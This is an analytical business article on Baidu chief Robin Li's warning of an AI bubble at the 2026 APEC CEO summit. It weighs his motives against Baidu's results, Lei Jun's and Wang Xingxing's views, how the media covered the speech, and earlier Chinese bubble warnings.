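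Baidu is also a large user of AI, with 37,000 agents in its offices, but its revenue has hardly changed and its operating profit has fallen by a quarter. By Li's own test, the company he presents as a model of the smart organisation is among the majority of companies that have not gained from AI.

AI may even have cost Baidu money, because users have less reason to click on an advertisement when its search engine answers their question directly. If those answers are useful, the benefit has gone to users, who don't pay for them. Baidu says it deliberately put users' experience ahead of short-term revenue, and also blames the economy and stronger competition.

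Still, Baidu might have done worse without AI. Its app lost 104 million monthly users in a year, and would probably have lost more if its search engine couldn't answer questions directly. The group's selling and administrative costs fell 17% over the year and its research spending fell 7%. AI may explain part of these declines, but Baidu doesn't break down the causes.

The cloud results are the strongest evidence in the accounts against Li's warning. Shen Dou, who runs Baidu's cloud business, said that some customers have moved AI from experiments into their core business and now need computing all the time. A company that signs a contract six times as long as its last one presumably expects a return. But if that company sells AI itself, its confidence is weak evidence of profits at ordinary businesses.

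### What Li stands to gain

Baidu makes its money in the layers where Li says competition is too fierce. It sells Kunlun chips, with new generations planned for 2027 and 2028, and nearly all of its growth comes from renting out computing. Li's warning is still consistent with Baidu's interests, because Baidu, like everyone else, needs AI to be profitable for its customers. If they can't earn anything from it, they will eventually stop renewing their long contracts, and Baidu will be left with the chips and the loans.

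A more suspicious reading is that Baidu is behind in models and wants to change the subject. Some investors worry that it trails Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, and they responded coolly to its latest model. Baidu replies that the model ranked second among the world's open models on a test of web programming. Baidu's position in models would matter less if buyers decided that all good models are much the same.

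This probably influences how often Li makes the point, but it doesn't explain where his view came from, because he already held it in 2023, when Baidu had one of the first Chinese chatbots. Shifting attention to applications would not obviously help Baidu now either, since its applications aren't growing.

His advice to reorganise serves Baidu more directly, because it helps to sell the company's agents and other products. Beijing Business Daily described the products at Baidu World as a complete set of infrastructure for Li's "new factory", with chips at the bottom and agents at the top. A customer persuaded by Li could buy from Baidu at any of these layers.

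Li also took some risk by using the word "bubble". Baidu is borrowing heavily to buy chips, and lenders who fear a bubble charge higher interest. In February Baidu said it was preparing to list its chip subsidiary, Kunlunxin, separately, and the price of its shares would depend on enthusiasm for AI. If Li had been purely self-interested, he might have praised applications without mentioning a bubble.

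### Motive and truth

Li's motives affect how strongly his warning counts as evidence, but not whether it is true. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that most companies have gained nothing from AI. An outsider with nothing to sell might have a 60% chance of giving Li's warning if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. After hearing it from that outsider, the listener should be about 86% confident that it is true.

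If Li would give the warning with a probability of 90% if it is true and 80% if it is false, because it helps Baidu either way, the listener's confidence in it should rise only from 50% to 53%. It should not fall, because even a biased speaker is slightly more likely to say something when it is true. These probabilities are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any speaker with a commercial interest in the claim.

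McKinsey's 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries found that 80% thought AI had made them more efficient, but only 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. Baidu's promotional article quotes these figures because they suit Baidu, but they come from McKinsey, so someone who distrusts Li can consider them without relying on his opinion.

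## How other executives, commentators and investors responded

The main reports of the summit don't mention any other Chinese technology executive warning of an AI bubble. Lei Jun, founder of the phone and car maker Xiaomi, came closest when he complained about what AI earns, but the reports of his speech don't include the word "bubble".

### Lei Jun's complaint about returns

Lei said that AI takes enormous investment but has few practical uses so far. He added that relatively few companies have made money in the current AI cycle, according to National Business Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. He said he had not seen a revolutionary AI car or phone in four years.

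Li asked whether the companies that buy AI earn more. Lei was probably talking about different companies, since the phrase he used, 商业闭环 ("closed commercial loop"), usually describes a seller whose product brings in enough money to cover its costs. A phone maker that spends 1 billion yuan on an AI assistant closes the loop only if customers buy more phones or accept higher prices. If every rival offers an assistant too, the phone maker may have to keep paying for AI just to keep its customers, like the law firms in the earlier example.

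Lei expects the money to come from AI in physical products such as phones, cars and robots. Xiaomi has worked on robots for about six years. One of its humanoid robots recently worked for eight hours in the company's car factory and recharged itself twice, according to remarks published by Sina Finance. Lei thinks such robots could become a bigger business than cars.

An eight-hour shift is a real achievement, but it doesn't show that the robot pays for itself. That depends on how fast it works, how often staff have to help it and what it costs, and the reports give no figures for these. A slow robot could still be worth buying, since one that worked 20 hours a day at half a person's speed would do ten hours of human work.

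After the summit, Lei told People's Daily that he feels some anxiety about AI and expects a "disruptive moment" within three or four years. Li is also optimistic but gave no date. If Lei is right, the breakthrough could come before chips bought now wear out, but investors would have little time left to profit from it.

### Why a robot maker sees a different problem

Wang Xingxing of Unitree called this moment the "most exciting" and is mainly waiting for a technical advance. He told the AI panel that most of the progress is still "below the water", out of public view, Yicai reported. The obstacle he named is that robots often need retraining in a new setting. This is a problem of generalisation, a model's ability to handle situations that its training did not cover. He thinks the industry has reached a tipping point and that a breakthrough may come soon.

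Having to train robots for each new setting matters a great deal to a robot maker. Suppose, for illustration, that a robot costs 100,000 yuan to build and training it for a new setting costs 200,000 yuan. A factory with 100 identical workstations needs that training only once, while 100 different homes need it 100 times.

| Cost per robot | 100 robots in one factory | 100 robots in 100 homes |
|---|---|---|
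| Today's model | 102,000 yuan | 300,000 yuan |
| A model that needs no new training | 100,000 yuan | 100,000 yuan |

A family willing to pay 150,000 yuan buys a robot only if the model improves.

By contrast, an office agent that can check contracts at one law firm can do most of the same work at another. If the second firm still earns nothing extra, the seller will naturally look for the cause in how that firm works.

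Yicai concluded that the two men don't contradict each other, because they are describing different stages of the industry. That is mostly right, but each man's explanation also serves his own business. Li's advice to reorganise helps Baidu, and a robot maker can blame its customers' disappointment on a model that will soon be better.

Wang also expects robots to need far more computing power than most people imagine. If he is right, robots could use capacity that would otherwise sit idle in the bubble Li warned about.

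Demand from robots may come too late for the chips being bought today. According to Wang, robot companies may now make tens of thousands of robots a year, and he is considering what happens when demand reaches millions or tens of millions. Output of 30,000 a year would take almost seven years to reach 3 million if it doubled annually, and a little over four if it tripled. Those chips might last five years, so robots would create enough demand in time only if production grew extremely fast. Robots may also do some of the computing on their own chips instead of in data centres.

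Wang said manufacturing, reliability, repairs and safety would become harder at that scale. He also said China is strong in manufacturing but weaker in the most advanced models, computing power and talent. Xinhua's *"협력과 신뢰로 아태 번영을"...APEC CEO 서밋 현장의 생생한 목소리* (2026), a Korean-language round-up of the summit, reports that he urged companies to work together on the technology and not become absorbed in fighting for market share.

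Deploying AI still requires official permission, even if models improve and customers reorganise. China Newsweek points out that APEC economies disagree about robots in factories. Japan and South Korea want them because their populations are ageing. Vietnam and Indonesia, where factories employ many people, worry about jobs. The United States encourages AI but watches its effects on security and employment.

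Companies that sell driverless cars depend on governments in a way that companies selling office software mostly don't, and Li used the summit to ask other economies to let in more robotaxis. Shenzhen itself reduced robotaxi services and suspended drone deliveries before the summit, according to an Associated Press report cited in *China's tech bosses and Musk head to Shenzhen for APEC CEO summit* (Stan, 2026). Those restrictions were short and made for a meeting of presidents, so they are weak evidence about normal policy.

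### What the other speakers talked about

Robin Zeng of CATL talked mainly about electrification. According to National Business Daily's headline, he said that opportunities far outweigh challenges and that electrification should spread from land to the sea and the sky. He also asked Li whether today's models are good enough, which was a question about AI's capabilities rather than its earnings.

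The agenda also included Wang Chuanfu, chairman of the carmaker BYD, and the chairmen of three big state banks, ICBC, Bank of China and Agricultural Bank of China. The main accounts of the AI discussion don't quote any of them on whether AI pays. The summit had seven themes, so they may have addressed it in sessions that got less coverage. The view of ICBC's Liao Lin, who sat on the AI panel with Li, would have been especially useful because bankers have to decide whether companies that borrow to buy chips can repay their loans.

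AFP reported that other business leaders were more optimistic than Li. Karan Bhatia, Google's head of government affairs, said "we are entering an economy driven by AI", in Noovo Info's French version of the report. He said Google's AI, including its chatbot Gemini, was reducing costs in several industries and making healthcare and farming more efficient. Brendan Nelson, president of Boeing Global, said online shopping and AI had increased air freight.

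Bhatia's claim comes closest to a counter-argument, because if AI is cutting costs across whole industries, many customers should be earning more. But AFP gives no figures for the savings, and Bhatia represents a company that sells AI. His examples could also be true even if most companies gain nothing.

Nelson's example fits Li's account well. AI probably increases air freight mainly because airlines carry chips and servers to new data centres. If so, the airlines are earning money from spending on the foundation layers and could lose that income if the spending fell.

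Bhatia and Nelson spoke on a different panel, and AFP doesn't present their remarks as replies to Li. The contrast is AFP's own.

### Which part of the speech made the headlines

Some of the differences in coverage come from timing. The Russian business news agency Prime (ПРАЙМ) emphasised practical use in *Глава Baidu рассказал, в чем заключается реальная ценность ИИ* (2026) ("The head of Baidu explains where the real value of AI lies"). It published the article at 10:28 a.m. Shenzhen time, a few minutes before Caixin's report on the opening dialogue, when Li probably hadn't made the bubble remark yet.

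The table gives the times at which each website published its version. Agencies may have sent their reports to customers earlier.

| Time in Shenzhen | Report | Main point of the headline |
|---|---|---|
| 10:28 | ПРАЙМ | Where AI's real value lies |
| 10:35 | Caixin | AI applications create chances to cooperate |
| 12:02 | Caixin | Companies must reorganise for AI |
| 12:54 | Cailian Press | Li is optimistic, and AI's share of Baidu's revenue will grow |
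| 14:11 | Phoenix | AI is a bubble if companies see no revenue or profit |
| 14:27 | TechNode | Li warns of a bubble as applications lag |
| 14:55 | AFP, in English | Li warns of a "bubble" before the APEC talks |
| 15:19 | The Paper | Weak adoption may lead to a bubble |
| 15:52 | Yicai | Why Wang and Li feel differently about AI |
| 16:07 | Reuters, on AsiaOne | AI must deliver profits to avoid a bubble |

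Caixin's second report and the Cailian Press dispatch both mention the bubble risk, so their editors knew about it but chose another headline. By the afternoon, most headlines included the word "bubble".

AFP connected the warning with Nvidia's results and with the meeting between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump planned for that Thursday. Its French report and the Reuters report left out Li's advice that companies reorganise. Chinese outlets gave this advice much more attention. Yicai explained his three principles, and Caixin put reorganisation in its headline.

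Xinhua's Korean round-up, published two days later, doesn't mention the bubble. It quotes Li as saying that companies should concentrate on their core business and work with partners, so that everyone's market grows. The choice of quotation may simply reflect the article's subject, trust and cooperation, though a state news agency also had a reason to prefer cheerful quotations from a summit that China was hosting.

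### Was Li trying to shape the debate?

Phoenix offered the most suspicious interpretation in the Chinese business press, arguing that Li was trying to control the narrative. On this theory, he would rather cool the industry down and set its rules himself than suffer when a bubble bursts. Phoenix noted that he chose to raise the risk publicly at an international summit, and that Baidu's shares had fallen further than those of China's other leading internet companies.

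The theory is plausible, but the article has no direct evidence of what Li intended. He was answering a question put to the panel, and he had said much the same a year earlier. Someone who wanted to cool the industry would probably also propose rules or ask companies to spend less, and Li did neither, according to reports of his speech. Baidu has also been borrowing to buy chips.

If Li wanted to change how people talk about AI, he only partly succeeded. He got the word "bubble" into headlines in several languages, but the reports don't show other speakers adopting it. Phoenix's summary was that the next stage of AI will depend on who makes money first. That sounds like a contest between AI companies, whereas Li was worried about their customers.

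### A joke about layoffs

Lei Jun's speech may have been the day's best-known AI speech on Chinese social media, though for a reason unrelated to AI. A user commented that Lei had seemed shy on stage, and a Xiaomi account replied that nerves were normal at such a big international event. The topic then reached the top of the trending list, China Newsweek reported. The magazine speculated that Lei might also have been nervous because the business case for AI is still unproven, which shows that a mainstream magazine took weak returns from AI for granted.

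Li's warning had its own hashtag. Nice科技AI (2026) summarised the speech in a social media post, *李彦宏APEC谈AI泡沫 称AI价值在应用层*, but objected to his claim that most companies had gained little from AI, joking that it may not have increased profits but has increased layoffs.

If companies replace employees with AI, their wage bills should fall and their profits should rise. Suppose a company dismisses ten people who each cost it 200,000 yuan a year, pays a total of 1 million yuan in severance, and buys AI tools for 1.2 million yuan a year to do their work.

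| | First year | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wages saved | 2.0 million yuan | 2.0 million yuan |
| AI tools | 1.2 million yuan | 1.2 million yuan |
| Severance | 1.0 million yuan | 0 |
| Change in profit | −0.2 million yuan | +0.8 million yuan |

In the first year, the company has fewer employees and less profit, as in the joke, but after that Li's complaint would no longer be true of it. Layoffs without profit can also have other causes. A company may be cutting staff because it is losing customers, and mention AI because that sounds better to investors. The post gives no figures, so readers can't tell from it how often any of this happens. The payroll studies mentioned earlier suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people in some jobs, which is a slower change than mass layoffs.

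### Who answered Li directly

The layoffs post is a direct reply to Li, but from someone with no known stake in the outcome. The full reports by Reuters, AFP, Yicai and Phoenix don't quote any rival, analyst or investor answering him by name. One may have done so in the following weeks, but the first coverage consisted mostly of Li's own words and journalists' interpretations. Baidu's share price fell, but investors were also reacting to its results, so the fall wasn't clearly a response to Li.

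Journalists often placed Li's warning beside earlier comments by other people. AFP quoted Kristalina Georgieva of the IMF, who said in October that if investors lost confidence in AI's future profits, the fall in share prices could create risks to financial stability. Her comment supports Li's concern but isn't an endorsement of his explanation.

The Chinese press was also debating a bubble before the summit. On 10 November, during the sell-off in chip shares, Caixin asked in the headline of an opinion piece whether the bubble had burst, since AI hardware shares had collapsed while application shares had soared. In October it had titled an interview with Xiong Youjun, a robotics executive, "there are no bubble industries, only bubble companies". Some AI companies could fail without most of the industry's spending going to waste. Li's warning is broader, since customers who earn nothing from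 AI are a problem for good suppliers as well as bad ones.

### Earlier bubble warnings from China

Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, gave a similar warning at an HSBC conference in Hong Kong in March 2025. He said he saw the beginning of a bubble in data centres, because some builders were raising money without customers lined up. He also doubted whether American companies needed to spend as much as they had announced. A month earlier, Alibaba had promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

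In November 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that he didn't expect an AI bubble within the next three years and that 380 billion yuan might not be enough. A year later, providers in China had sold out of computing power and the price of renting it was rising quickly, the opposite of the empty data centres Tsai had worried about. Some of the data centres that had no customers in March 2025 have probably found them since. Anyone who stopped building after Tsai's speech would have missed a very profitable year for renting out chips, though data centre owners may still not earn back what they spent.

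China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, gave its own warning about humanoid robots in November 2025. A spokeswoman said that China had more than 150 companies making them, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned that very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research, and said that a new industry has to balance rapid growth against the risk of a bubble.

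Her complaint resembles what Li said in 2023 about China's hundreds of similar models. A year after her warning, manufacturers were making many more robots, but Wang was still waiting for one that could easily take on new work. It is too early to say that the agency was wrong, because a company can sell robots to laboratories and exhibitions for some time before it has to show that they save a factory money.

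An investor can test Tsai's warning by counting empty data centres, and the agency's by watching how many robot makers fail. Li's takes longer to test, because his customers' profits depend on many things besides AI and may take years to change. Tsai's experience is a reason to be cautious about dating any crash, but a shortage of computing power doesn't show whether its users are earning more.

### What APEC's officials said

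APEC's officials talked more about safety than about returns. Chen Xu, who chaired the senior officials' meetings that prepare for the leaders' summit, spoke to the press on the same day as Li. According to *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, he said members had discussed the safe deployment and responsible use of AI and reached an important consensus. They had also discussed for the first time how data drives the growth of AI. The report doesn't mention profits or a bubble.

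Xi came a little closer to Li's subject when he spoke to the leaders on 19 November. He called innovation the main driving force of development and asked members to "facilitate the commercialization of innovation outcomes", as quoted in *High stakes in the tech capital* (2026). Commercialisation usually means turning an invention into a product that people buy, which AI companies have already done on a huge scale. Li was asking what happens to the buyers afterwards. The APEC forum in Chengdu in July was nearer to his concern than either man's remarks in November, because participants there discussed how to get the benefits of AI to businesses and communities.
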